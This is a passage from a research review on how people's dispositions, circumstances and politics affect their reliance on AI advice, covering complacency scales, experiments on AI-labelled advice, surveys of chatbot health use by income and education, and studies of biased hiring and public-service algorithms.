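Researchers use questionnaires to measure complacency potential, a person's general tendency to monitor automation too little. In the original scale, which Singh and colleagues published in 1993, people rate how much they agree with statements about particular technologies, such as that they feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues argue in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) that this scale mainly measures trust and that some of its examples,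 such as video recorders, are out of date.

Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new statements that name no particular device and tested them on 475 online workers. The answers formed two scales. One measures willingness to hand over work, with statements such as "Automation should be used to ease people's workload." The other measures reluctance to monitor, such as the belief that constantly watching an automated system wastes time. The two scales correlated at only 0.14, so someone who is happy to delegate a task may still intend to monitor it.

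Merritt and colleagues tested whether the scales predicted behaviour by asking people how often they would monitor automation in five imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car while very busy.

| Scale | Correlation with how often people said they would monitor |
|---|---|
| Original 1993 scale (12 of its 16 statements) | −0.08 |
| Willingness to hand over work | −0.07 |
| Reluctance to monitor | −0.38 |

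People who were more reluctant to monitor said they would do less of it. (The paper in one place describes high scorers on this scale as less complacent, but the wording of the statements shows they are more complacent.) A correlation of −0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation between people (0.38² = 0.14). Even this test favours finding a link, since it compares what people say about monitoring in general with what they say they would do in particular cases.

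Harbarth and colleagues compared people's scores on a German version of the questionnaire with their actual choices. Neither scale correlated significantly with how often people followed wrong recommendations. With 90 participants, they would very probably have detected a correlation as strong as 0.38, but might have missed a weaker one. Each person received only four wrong recommendations, so the measure of behaviour was rough.

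The questionnaire may predict checking better in the conditions it was written for. Many of its statements are about people with a lot to do, but the route task gave participants only one thing to do at a time. Until someone shows that the questionnaire predicts whether people actually check advice, its scores are best read as measures of attitude.

### Attitudes to AI and the source of advice

The Lancaster study, *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), compared how people responded to advice attributed to AI and to the same advice attributed to humans. In the study, 295 online participants judged whether each of 80 faces was a photograph of a real person or a synthetic image. Each face came with a prediction, supposedly from either an algorithm or a group of human experts. The researchers had made up the predictions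 so that exactly half were wrong.

The label made no significant difference on average. Participants agreed with 48.4 of the 80 predictions when these were labelled as coming from AI and 46.9 when they were labelled as coming from humans. They classified 66% of the faces correctly with the AI label and 67% with the human label.

Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the predictions strategically, because they agreed with 30.3 of the 40 right ones and only 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones. But people who ignored the predictions would show a similar pattern, since they can often recognise a synthetic face themselves. At the unaided accuracy of 67% that the researchers use for comparison, they would agree with about 27 of the right predictions and 13 of the wrong ones. The advice therefore seems to have changed about four answers in each set of 40, which suggests that participants had little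 ability to tell good advice from bad. Participants who said they always used the predictions were also less accurate than those who said they used them sometimes or never.

Participants completed a questionnaire on their attitudes to AI after the task. According to Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making*, people with more positive attitudes were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones if they had received AI guidance, but not if they had received human guidance. This makes general carelessness a less likely explanation, because careless people should do badly whether the guidance is labelled as AI or human.

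Lancaster University describes the attitudes as having "produced" the poorer performance, which is a stronger claim than the design supports because the researchers randomly assigned the labels but not the attitudes. Finding a significant relationship in one group and no significant relationship in the other also doesn't by itself establish an interaction, because the two relationships may be too similar to tell apart. Establishing one requires comparing the two relationships directly, and 295 people is a fairly small sample for that.

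### Knowledge of AI

Knowing a little about AI may make people more vulnerable to its mistakes than knowing nothing. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this with 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants identified aircraft in a national-security scenario, with help from a human or AI decision aid.

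The researchers combined a person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into what they call background. They expected people with no background to be wary of AI, people with a little to overestimate their understanding of it, and people with a lot to know when it is useful and when to question it. This pattern is a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge of a subject are overconfident about it.

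The results broadly fitted this prediction. People with the least background were slightly averse to the AI's advice. Automation bias appeared among those with somewhat more background and levelled off among those with the most. Researchers who tested only for a steady rise or fall would miss this pattern, and two studies could reach opposite conclusions if one sampled novices and the other frequent users. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's trust in AI and whether the researchers described the aid as highly competent.

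Horowitz and Kahn's large sample makes their study better suited than the others to detecting complicated patterns. But people who know a lot about AI probably also differ from those who know little in education, age and occupation, so the curve doesn't show what would happen if a person learned more. Identifying an aircraft in a survey is also quite different from deciding whether to take a chatbot's advice about a pension.

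*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports lower automation bias among people from the United States Military Academy than among the general public. The military group was also better calibrated in its views of AI. Training is one possible reason for the lower bias, but the academy selects its students, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of selection.

### Older adults and counterarguments

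Studies of AI advice often recruit students or people who work online, and few include many people over 65. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 Japanese students aged 19 to 28 with 74 people aged 65 to 83. Each participant considered two moral dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one, pulling a switch diverts the trolley, which kills one person instead. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge into its path.

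Participants judged whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one person, watched a recording of ChatGPT writing an argument for the opposite view, read the argument aloud, and judged again.

| Changed from acceptable to unacceptable, or the reverse | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge | 32% | 41% |

The overall age difference in reversals could be due to chance (p = 0.08). But when Tamura and colleagues measured how far people's ratings moved, they found that older adults' ratings moved significantly further in the switch dilemma, and they found no age difference in the footbridge dilemma. Older adults changed more even though they had been more confident in their first judgements.

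Older adults who reversed their judgement on the footbridge dilemma scored lower on nine of ten tests of cognitive function than those who did not. The researchers found no such difference among younger adults, or among older adults in the switch dilemma. They tested several combinations and had not registered their predictions in advance, so this result needs repeating.

Age is also hard to separate from familiarity with chatbots, because 84% of the younger group had used one before and only 12% of the older group had. Prior use did not predict reversal in a statistical model that also included age, but with so few experienced older adults, there was little data to separate the two effects.

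General trust in AI did not predict who changed their mind either, in contrast to the puzzle experiments. One reason may be that the trust questionnaire includes statements about whether AI generally gives correct results, a belief that matters less when a question has no correct answer. In both dilemmas, people who found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse their judgement. People who lacked confidence in their first answer were also more likely to do so in the switch dilemma.

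For the same reason, the study measures persuasion and can't show over-reliance. Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument may be reasonable. The study also had no group that heard the argument from a human, or that judged the dilemma twice without hearing an argument, so some reversals may have had nothing to do with AI.

### Combinations that remain untested

These experiments cover only part of the ground between dispositions, circumstances and system features.

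| Experiment | What researchers measured in the user | Circumstance varied | Feature varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles | Trust, need for cognition, fluid intelligence | Time limit, or payment with feedback | Accuracy of the advice |
| Route advice | Expected performance, complacency potential | None | Accuracy, explanation |
| Real and synthetic faces | Attitudes to AI, trust in people | None | Accuracy, human or AI label |
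| Aircraft identification | Knowledge of AI, trust, self-confidence | Task difficulty | Human or AI aid, described competence |
| Moral dilemmas | Age, cognitive function, trust, confidence | None | None |

The biggest gap is in the user's circumstances. None of these experiments varied how much money people had, whether they could ask a knowledgeable friend, or how much time or money it took to check the advice. In the puzzle and route experiments, checking took only a few moments of thought or a look at the map. The results therefore can't show whether a trusting user who has a nurse in the family checks more often than an equally trusting user who would have to pay for an appointment.

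None of the five experiments tested users' dispositions together with links to sources, stated uncertainty or flattery, which are all features of ordinary chatbots. The sycophancy experiments described earlier found a stronger effect among people who considered the adviser objective, but they did not examine whether this depended on people's circumstances. The five experiments also did not follow people over months of use, during which trust and habits could change together.

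Testing all three groups of causes at once would require a very large sample. Suppose that confident wording affects trusting users more than sceptical ones, and that this difference grows by 5 points when advice takes more effort to check. In an experiment with eight equal groups, the standard error of this three-way interaction is 8σ ÷ √n, or 20 points with 400 people. To detect the 5-point effect as reliably as the 20-point main effect in the invented example, researchers would need 256 times as many participants, or 102,400.

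They could reduce that number by giving each participant many questions and varying the advice between questions, as Shaw and Nave did. They could also increase the differences in circumstances. For example, an experimenter could measure participants' trust before the task, give them some money, and charge some of them 5p and others £1 to open a document that confirms or contradicts the AI. Recording who paid would measure checking directly, including when the advice was right.

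## Surveys of income, education and access to human advice

Researchers can't assign people to be poor or to leave school early, so most evidence on how money and education affect the use of AI advice comes from surveys. Surveys can measure how many people in each group use chatbots and how far they say they trust the answers. They rarely measure over-reliance, because researchers would have to know whether the advice was wrong and whether the person followed it. Frequency of use doesn't measure it either, since someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day may check every answer.

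### Trust by topic, education and age

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports an online survey of 2,002 adults from December 2025. Each person rated how much they trusted several sources of information on two of six topics.

| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
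| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

On every topic, people trusted chatbots less than experts and online search but more than newspapers, television and social media. Enock and Margetts point out that people may still choose a source they trust enough over a better one that is harder to reach.

Regular use was the strongest predictor of trust. People who used a chatbot at least once a week had between 3.3 and 4.5 times the odds of trusting it, depending on the topic. The difference in likelihood was smaller than the difference in odds. On legal matters, where the odds ratio was highest, the survey's totals imply that roughly 80% of regular users and 46% of everyone else trusted chatbots at least somewhat. The survey can't show whether using chatbots builds trust or whether people who already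 trust chatbots use them more.

Graduates and non-graduates did not differ significantly in how much they trusted chatbots on any topic. On health, graduates had 28% lower odds of trusting chatbots than non-graduates who used them about as often, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 50% lower to 3% higher. Only about 640 people rated each topic, so the survey could have missed a modest difference.

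Each additional decade of age raised the odds of trusting chatbots on elections, legal matters and health by 12% to 14%. Over four decades, the increase for health compounds to about 70% (1.14⁴ ≈ 1.69). These estimates compare people of different ages with similar use, so they don't mean that older people as a whole trust chatbots more.

Education mattered more for what people did with chatbots. Among regular users, graduates had 86% higher odds of using them for practical tasks such as writing or looking up facts. But they were not significantly more likely to use chatbots for personal and emotional support, which 31% of regular users did at least occasionally. The education gap may therefore be smaller for personal advice than for work and study.

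Enock and Margetts give no results by income. Their sample came from an online panel in which 59% had a degree and 93% had used a chatbot. They cite a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC, which found that 58% had used one. Their sample probably under-represented people with little schooling or poor internet access, whose circumstances matter most here.

### Heavier use among the better-off

In the United States, people with more money and education are more likely to ask chatbots about their health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults. The survey counted anyone who had ever used a chatbot for at least one of eight health-related reasons, such as working out what was causing a symptom.

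| Group | Use chatbots for health |
|---|---|
| Upper income | 48% |
| Middle income | 33% |
| Lower income | 28% |
| College graduates | 44% |
| Some college | 34% |
| High school or less | 23% |

The gap looks smaller for habitual use. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled 2,480 adults in May and found that about three in ten across income and education groups used AI for health information at least monthly. Perhaps better-off people are more likely to have tried it, while regular use is more evenly spread. Neither poll suggests that poorer people use chatbots for health more than richer people do.

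Poorer people may be turning to social media, a different free source. In the same KFF poll, 40% of those with incomes of $40,000 or less used it for health information at least monthly, compared with 31% of all adults.

Kikuchi and colleagues note that the pattern for health use resembles that for chatbot use in general. Part of the income gap may therefore come from differences in who uses chatbots at all, for instance because office jobs introduce people to them. Among people who already use chatbots, the gap could be smaller or even reversed.

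Use was more closely related to attitudes than to income. Among people who felt more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI, 60% used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who felt more concerned. But the excitement could also have come from good experiences with a chatbot.

### Cost and access as reasons for asking

Estimates of how many people turn to AI because human advice costs too much depend heavily on the wording of the question. In the Pew survey, about two thirds of adults who used chatbots for health (22% of all adults) said they used them to get health information at little or no cost. In an earlier poll by KFF (2026), conducted in February and March, 19% of AI health users cited being unable to afford a provider as a "major reason". People with good insurance can also like free information, so the Pew figure is a poor measure of hardship.

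A third survey, reported in West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of, Seeing a Doctor* (2026), distinguished unwillingness to pay for care from inability to pay. It questioned a Gallup panel of 5,660 adults in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, 27% said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they were unable to. Time and access also played a part, with 42% wanting help outside normal hours, 21% having no time to make an appointment and 16% unable to reach a provider. In addition, 21% had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider.

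In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report from the same survey that 32% of people in households earning less than $24,000 had used AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. In KFF's earlier poll, 32% of users with incomes below $40,000 named cost as a major reason for using AI, and 25% named not having a regular provider or an appointment.

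These figures are compatible with heavier use among the better-off, because a group can use AI less overall and still depend on it more as a substitute for a doctor. If 28% of lower-income adults use chatbots for health and 32% of those users couldn't pay for a visit, then about 9% of all lower-income adults use them for that reason. The same calculation for the best-off gives about 1% (48% × 2%). This is only a rough guide, because the two polls used different income brackets and time periods.

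In KFF's earlier poll, 38% of users under 30 gave the lack of a provider or an appointment as a major reason, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. KFF notes that younger adults also tend to have lower incomes and are less likely to be insured. An apparent effect of age may therefore be partly an effect of income, or vice versa.

Young people who ask chatbots for help may also have people to talk to. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) describes a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24. Those who had used a chatbot for mental health support in the previous month were 50% more likely to have asked friends for advice and 63% more likely to have turned to family, but no more likely to have seen a professional. The senior researcher suggested that cost or lack of access might encourage chatbot use, but the reported results don't test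 this. Friends and family can offer comfort and a second opinion, though they may be unable to spot bad clinical advice.

The evidence on money is thinner and comes from commercial surveys. TechRadar's *Younger adults will consult AI before a financial advisor on money problems* reports a survey of 2,000 UK adults by the research company Attest. Among people under 45, 11% sought financial advice from chatbots and 9% from human advisers, while 41% said they would accept AI advice if it was cheaper than a professional's. That 41% were predicting their own behaviour at an unspecified price, and their willingness to take cheaper advice doesn't show that they can't afford a professional.

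In a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults by Pearl.com, 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice, according to PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (2026). Pearl.com is a professional-services platform, so it may gain if people distrust chatbots. A loss doesn't prove that the advice was bad, since a sensible investment can fall in value.

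For legal questions, the UK survey's figure of 69% measures trust in chatbots' information. It doesn't show how many of those respondents had a dispute and couldn't afford a solicitor.

### Following up with a professional

These polls' closest measure of whether people check AI advice is whether they see a doctor afterward. In KFF's earlier poll, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. Some of those who didn't follow up, such as people with a mild cold, may not have needed to.

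KFF reports that younger adults were more likely to use AI and then not follow up with a professional, but its percentages are shares of all young adults, including those who never used AI. For physical health, 36% of adults under 30 used AI and 21% used it without following up, so about 58% of young users did not follow up, compared with 42% of users of all ages. For mental health, the figures are 57% of young users and 58% of users of all ages. Young people's greater use of AI therefore explains most of the apparent gap in mental health, but for physical health, young users do seem less likely to see a professional.

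KFF gives no similar breakdown by income. If poorer users did have a lower rate, the reason could be the price of a visit as well as complacency.

Some people forgo care after consulting AI. In the survey that Raynes and Maese report, 14% of recent users said AI advice had led them to skip a visit in the previous 30 days. Raynes and Maese project this to about 14 million adults, which appears too high because West Health estimates that about 66 million Americans have ever used AI for health, and 14% of that is about 9 million.

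Only 4% of the recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information, and about a third distrusted it. Many people evidently consult a source they doubt, which fits the view that people can rely on AI because they lack alternatives. However, the published figures don't include how much the people who skipped a visit trusted the information, and they may have trusted it more than other users did.

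People's confidence in their own judgement may also be a clue to their complacency. In KFF's May poll, 56% of adults were at least somewhat confident that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot. Graduates and people earning $90,000 or more were more confident than others. When KFF asked a similar question in 2024, 56% were not confident. This confidence could reflect real skill, or it could lead people to skip checks they need, as it apparently did for the clinicians who denied that AI had misled them.

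KFF suggests that confidence may be why few people verify what they find, but its results on verification cover only people who used social media for health information. Of these, 36% said they checked with a health professional at least most of the time and 35% consulted another online source. AI users might check more or less often.

### Schooling and knowledge of AI

Years of education are a poor guide to whether someone understands chatbots. In *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, Hossain (2026) studied AI literacy among people with similar amounts of schooling. The 382 participants attended a US university where over half the undergraduates belong to minority groups and about a third are the first in their families to go to college. They rated statements about how they used AI for academic writing, and Hossain assigned each student to the type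 of reliance on which they scored highest.

| Type of reliance | How the student uses AI | Share of students |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Uses it deliberately and checks what it produces | 34.3% |
| Instrumental | Gives it limited tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence | 30.9% |
| Dialogic | Develops ideas with it over repeated exchanges | 30.4% |
| Dependent | Hands over the writing and checks little | 4.5% |

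Students who scored one point higher on a seven-point measure of AI literacy had about one ninth the odds of being Dependent rather than Strategic. The measure appears to average two scales, one for knowledge of AI and one for past experience with it. The analysis holds experience constant, so knowledge must rise two points to raise the average by one. Students who scored one point higher on knowledge alone therefore had about one third the odds (√0.11 ≈ 0.33), which is still a large difference. Students with more experience but the same knowledge had higher odds of being Dependent.

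The result is tentative because only 17 students were Dependent, and some others may not have wanted to admit how little they checked. Students also rated their own literacy, using statements such as "I can detect errors and bias in AI-generated content." Someone who agrees with that is likely to agree with the Strategic statement about evaluating AI output before using it, whether or not they do either well.

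First-generation students scored somewhat higher than other students on overall reliance, but the difference became small and statistically insignificant once Hossain accounted for AI literacy, experience and how useful students thought AI was. The overall score doesn't measure over-reliance, because it averages all 20 statements, including those about checking facts. A student who verifies everything can therefore appear to rely on AI more.

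Hossain found that first-generation students had about twice the odds of being Instrumental rather than Strategic. Neither they nor students of lower socio-economic status showed a clear difference in the odds of being Dependent, but there were too few Dependent students to rule out a large difference in either direction. In interviews, 11 of 14 students cited time pressure and efficiency as reasons for using AI, which suggests that lack of time matters even among people at the same university.

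In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found across several studies that people with lower AI literacy were generally more willing to use AI. These people were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did things that seem to require human qualities. The researchers did not find that they considered AI more capable or more ethical. The link between lower literacy and willingness to use AI was weaker for tasks that don't seem to require human qualities.

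This finding need not conflict with the heavier use of chatbots among graduates, because a graduate can know little about AI, and whether people use it depends on their jobs and internet access as well as their willingness. Being receptive to AI is also not enough to make someone complacent about it.

In an earlier study in India, *"Because AI is 100% right and safe"*, Kapania and colleagues (2022) interviewed 32 people and surveyed 459, of whom 79.2% said they would accept AI decisions. The researchers describe this as AI authority, a legitimate power to influence people's actions without adequate evidence of the system's capabilities. It appeared as faith in AI, forgiveness of its mistakes, gratitude and self-blame.

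Self-blame is especially relevant to complacency because users who blame a bad answer on their own wording have no reason to expect more bad answers, so they keep trusting the system. Kapania and colleagues' study predates ChatGPT and did not ask participants about chatbot advice. In the later American survey, one in five people who used AI for health had felt dismissed by a provider, which suggests that disappointment with human care is a further reason for turning to AI. But the survey also found widespread doubt about AI's accuracy, so people who are disappointed with doctors do not necessarily trust AI.

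### Less watchful, or unable to check

Suppose a survey found that poorer people checked AI advice less. Disadvantage might make people complacent, perhaps because they have had less chance to learn how chatbots fail or are too tired and busy to think about it. Or they might see the need for a check but be unable to afford one. In the cost-of-checking formula, the first explanation mainly concerns the believed chance of error and the second the verification cost.

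The existing evidence supports parts of both explanations. People with low incomes are clearly more likely to say they used AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor, as the second explanation predicts. The studies by Hossain and by Tully and colleagues make the first explanation plausible for people who know little about AI, but not for people with little money or schooling in general. The UK survey found no reliable difference in trust between people with more and less education.

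The explanations make different predictions that researchers could test.

| What researchers could measure | If disadvantage makes people less watchful | If checking is out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| How often users think the chatbot is wrong | Poorer users give lower estimates | Estimates are similar across incomes |
| Quick, free checks, such as opening a source | Poorer users skip them more often | Use is similar across incomes |
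| Response to a free human adviser | The gap in checking remains | The gap shrinks or disappears |

An experiment with a free adviser would be the most direct test of whether price explains why lower-income users consult people less often. Suppose that when advice costs £30, 10% of lower-income chatbot users and 40% of higher-income users consult someone before acting. Researchers then offer a random half of each group a free call, and the rates in that half are 45% and 50%. The gap has fallen from 30 points to 5, so price accounted for most of it. If the free call had instead raised both rates by 10 points, the gap would still be 30 points, and the researchers would have to look for another cause, such as trust or lack of time. They would also need to plant some wrong chatbot answers to find out whether the extra consultations caught them.

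Changes in insurance eligibility could provide similar evidence without an experiment. Most Americans become eligible for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, at 65, so researchers could compare how often people just below and just above that age see a doctor after consulting a chatbot. They would need a large sample, because only 17% of people aged 65 and over in the Pew survey used chatbots for health.

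Both explanations could also be true of the same person at different times. Someone who gets apparently good advice from a chatbot for a year, and can't afford to have it checked, may come to trust the chatbot too much and ignore a free adviser when one becomes available. A single survey can't detect this sequence, so researchers would have to follow the same people over time and record their access to advice, their estimates of the chatbot's error rate and the checks they make.

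## Political attitudes, trust in institutions and national setting

Politics may also affect whether people check AI advice. A person's ideology may shape what they think of AI in general. People who distrust officials, journalists or experts may see a machine as a neutral alternative. A government may also introduce algorithmic advice into its staff's dealings with the citizens who depend on them, whatever either group thinks of AI.

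Each of these factors would produce a different pattern in how often people check AI answers. If ideology matters, people on the left and right should check at different rates. If distrust matters, people with the least faith in human institutions should check least, whichever party they support. If the government's use of algorithms matters, checking should depend mainly on the rules officials work under and how easily citizens can challenge a decision.

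### Trust and ideology in ten countries

Araujo, Brosius and colleagues (2023), in *Humans vs. AI*, surveyed 6,643 people in the Czech Republic, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden in July 2019. Respondents used seven-point scales to rate automated decisions by AI and their trust in institutions such as parliament, and placed themselves on an 11-point left-right scale. The researchers compared the ratings of AI decisions with institutional trust and political position, holding age, income, education and several other characteristics constant.

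| Rating of AI decisions | Average | Per extra point of institutional trust | Per point further right | Per unit of squared distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 4.07 | +0.160 | – | – |
| Fair | 3.75 | +0.147 | – | −0.006 |
| Objective | 3.81 | +0.145 | – | −0.006 |
| Risky | 4.76 | −0.062 | – | +0.009 |
| Open to manipulation | 4.80 | −0.082 | +0.015 | +0.011 |

A dash marks a coefficient that could be due to chance. Someone three points higher in institutional trust rated AI about half a point more useful (3 × 0.160 = 0.48). Ideology mattered much less, with people on the far right only 0.15 points more concerned about manipulation than people on the far left, ten points away. People far from the centre were somewhat more critical. At either end of the scale, where the squared distance from the centre is 25, perceived risk was about 0.23 points higher than at the centre.

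In these results, people who distrusted parliament rated AI as less objective, which is evidence against the idea that distrust of government makes machines look neutral. Araujo and colleagues suggest that people who trust institutions may assume that effective laws and regulators keep AI under control.

Distrust of journalists fits the idea better. Respondents also rated whether a human professional or an AI would decide more accurately in several media tasks, from 1 (human) to 7 (AI). People who trusted the media less gave ratings closer to the AI end for recommending and writing news, as did people further to the right. Ratings from the far left and far right differed by about 0.4 points for recommending news and 0.5 for writing it. Most people still favoured journalists, so a rating closer to the AI end often meant only a weaker preference for humans.

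The link with media trust was also weak. People who trusted the media three points less leaned about 0.2 points more towards AI for recommending news, while those who trusted institutions three points less leaned about 0.18 points the other way. For someone who distrusted both, the two effects nearly cancel out. Any advantage AI gains from distrust may therefore depend on which people it would replace. In the 2025 UK survey described earlier, people trusted chatbots more than newspapers and television but less than experts.

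All this evidence is about attitudes rather than behaviour. Araujo and colleagues asked about automated decisions in general, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, and gave participants no advice to follow or check. Their results can't show whether people who trust parliament are more complacent about a chatbot's advice.

Even if attitudes to AI affect how much users check its advice, politics may affect checking less than it affects those attitudes. The three-point difference in institutional trust corresponds to a difference of 0.48 points in perceived usefulness, or about 0.38 standard deviations. Suppose that each standard deviation in perceived usefulness increased how often users follow wrong advice by 0.3 standard deviations, and that institutional trust had no other effect. The difference in trust would then change how often they follow wrong advice by only about 0.11 standard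 deviations (0.38 × 0.3).

A favourable opinion of AI needn't mean that someone will follow it uncritically. Respondents who enjoyed effortful thinking rated AI as more useful, fair and objective, but in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people with this trait consulted the chatbot less and did better when it was wrong. The two groups judged very different systems, however.

### Differences between countries

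The ten countries differed only slightly. Polish respondents gave some of the highest ratings for usefulness, fairness and objectivity, and French respondents some of the lowest. People in Germany and France were among the most worried about risk and manipulation. Ten countries are too few to establish whether national laws, media or experience of automation explain these differences.

Comparing separate national surveys is even harder. Most respondents in Kapania and colleagues' Indian study said they would accept AI decisions, which seems far more favourable than the cautious European ratings. But the studies used different questions and recruitment methods, so the contrast may have little to do with nationality.

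To test whether national setting affects checking, researchers would need to give people in several countries the same advice, with the same planted errors and the same way of looking up the truth. Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment gave people in nine countries the same task, but they designed it mainly to study knowledge of AI. Any difference between countries could still reflect how hard the advice is to check, for example where doctors are scarce, rather than trust.

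### Advice that fits a stereotype

Political attitudes may influence which pieces of advice people follow more than how readily they follow AI in general. Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits one's existing beliefs or stereotypes. A manager who questions a low score for an applicant named Michael but accepts the same score for one named Mehmet shows selective adherence, even if the manager follows algorithms no more often than other people do.

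Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, trace the concept to experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who showed citizens in the Netherlands predictions of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the same teachers. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so there was no sign of a bias specific to automation.

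In a further experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The effect was similar for algorithmic and human advice. Selective adherence therefore looks like an ordinary human prejudice that people can act on by following algorithmic advice, and replacing the algorithm with a human expert would not remove it.

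It can be sensible for users to rely more on advice that matches their own view. Suppose a user answers 70% of two-choice questions correctly, an AI answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 56% of questions and both are wrong on 6%. When they agree, the chance that their answer is right is 56 ÷ (56 + 6), or about 90%. When they disagree, the AI is right only about 63% of the time, so the user has much more reason to check.

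That argument fails when the user and the AI share a source of error. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach note that developers often train hiring algorithms on past hiring decisions, which may reflect employers' prejudices. If a recruiter holds the same prejudice, their agreement with the algorithm is little evidence that it is right, and they will feel most confident about the recommendations that reflect that prejudice, even though those need the most checking.

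#### A biased hiring algorithm

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach asked 260 German-speaking adults to test what they believed was a hiring algorithm. For each of two jobs, participants saw eight applicants with a photo, name, age, qualifications and score out of 100. They could change any score before seeing which two applicants the system had selected. Two applicants for each job had Turkish names, and each had an equally qualified German counterpart.

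Half the participants saw nearly identical scores for equally qualified applicants. The other half saw scores about ten points lower for the Turkish applicants, who also never reached the final selection. When the researchers later asked directly whether the algorithm had favoured German applicants, 54 of the 130 participants in the biased condition said yes, as did 15 of the 130 in the fair condition. If the same share of participants in the biased condition would have said yes even without bias, only about a third detected it (39 ÷ 115 ≈ 34%).

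Participants still partly corrected the scores. Compared with edits in the fair condition, edits in the biased condition raised the Turkish applicants' scores by about two points on average and lowered their German counterparts' scores by about two, closing roughly four points of the ten-point gap. People who edited the scores more were no more likely to report a bias. They may have corrected individual scores that looked wrong without noticing the pattern.

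Of the people who objected to the final selection for the manager's job, 52% reported the bias, compared with 23% of those who were satisfied. Seeing the bias may have made people dissatisfied, or people who were already dissatisfied may have looked harder for a reason.

The experiment offers only weak evidence of selective adherence. Participants with warmer feelings towards Turkish people made somewhat larger changes to the scores for the manager's job (a correlation of 0.16 in size), but not for the software developer's job. The researchers tested six such correlations, so one might well appear by chance. The measure also counted every change to any applicant's score, including changes that harmed Turkish applicants, and the analysis appears to include participants who saw fair scores.

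Each extra point on the five-point scale of negative feelings towards Turkish people went with about twice the odds of not reporting a bias. But this analysis also seems to combine the two conditions, and half of the participants had no bias to notice. The statistical model classified 73.5% of people correctly, which is no better than guessing that nobody reported a bias in favour of Germans, because 191 of the 260 participants didn't.

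The experiment shows that many people overlook a systematic bias even when the candidates' qualifications are on the same screen. Most participants had no experience of recruitment and nobody's job depended on their choices, so professional recruiters might do better or worse.

### Algorithms in public services

Public officials often know a lot about the cases they decide, which could help them catch errors or make them more attached to their first impressions. *‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a crime prediction system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgement. Adding explanations did not affect their trust.

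Such officers can protect the public from some of an algorithm's mistakes, because they don't follow it blindly. But they may also ignore a fair algorithm's recommendation if they find it implausible, so the algorithm may do little to correct an officer's prejudice.

Officers in a real police force may have less room for judgement. *Trust, Automation Bias and Aversion* (Gsenger and Strle, 2021), a review of attitudes to automated decisions, describes officers who follow the patrol route recommended by a predictive system because they would have to justify taking a different one. It also describes child-welfare caseworkers in Pennsylvania who adjusted their own risk estimates towards a model's, although they were free to disagree with it.

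When officials must justify departing from a model's estimate, rejecting it takes extra work even after they have found an error. The cost-benefit formula for checking leaves this out, because it assumes that anyone who discovers a mistake can act on it. Suppose that a check takes a caseworker five minutes, but rejecting the estimate means two hours of paperwork. A caseworker who would not go on to reject the estimate has little reason to check it, and changing their attitude to AI would not shorten the paperwork.

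Citizens may have no choice about whether to accept an automated decision. Gsenger and Strle point out that people can hardly object to an automated credit score. A benefits claimant may be in a similar position, so accepting an official decision is poor evidence of complacency.

#### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay large sums. It used an algorithm to help choose which claims to investigate, and the algorithm counted foreign nationality as a risk factor. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

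Shortly afterwards, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated their experiment on teachers, using Dutch civil servants as participants. They again found no general automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either, although the scandal itself seemed to be a real example of it. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination and biased algorithms.

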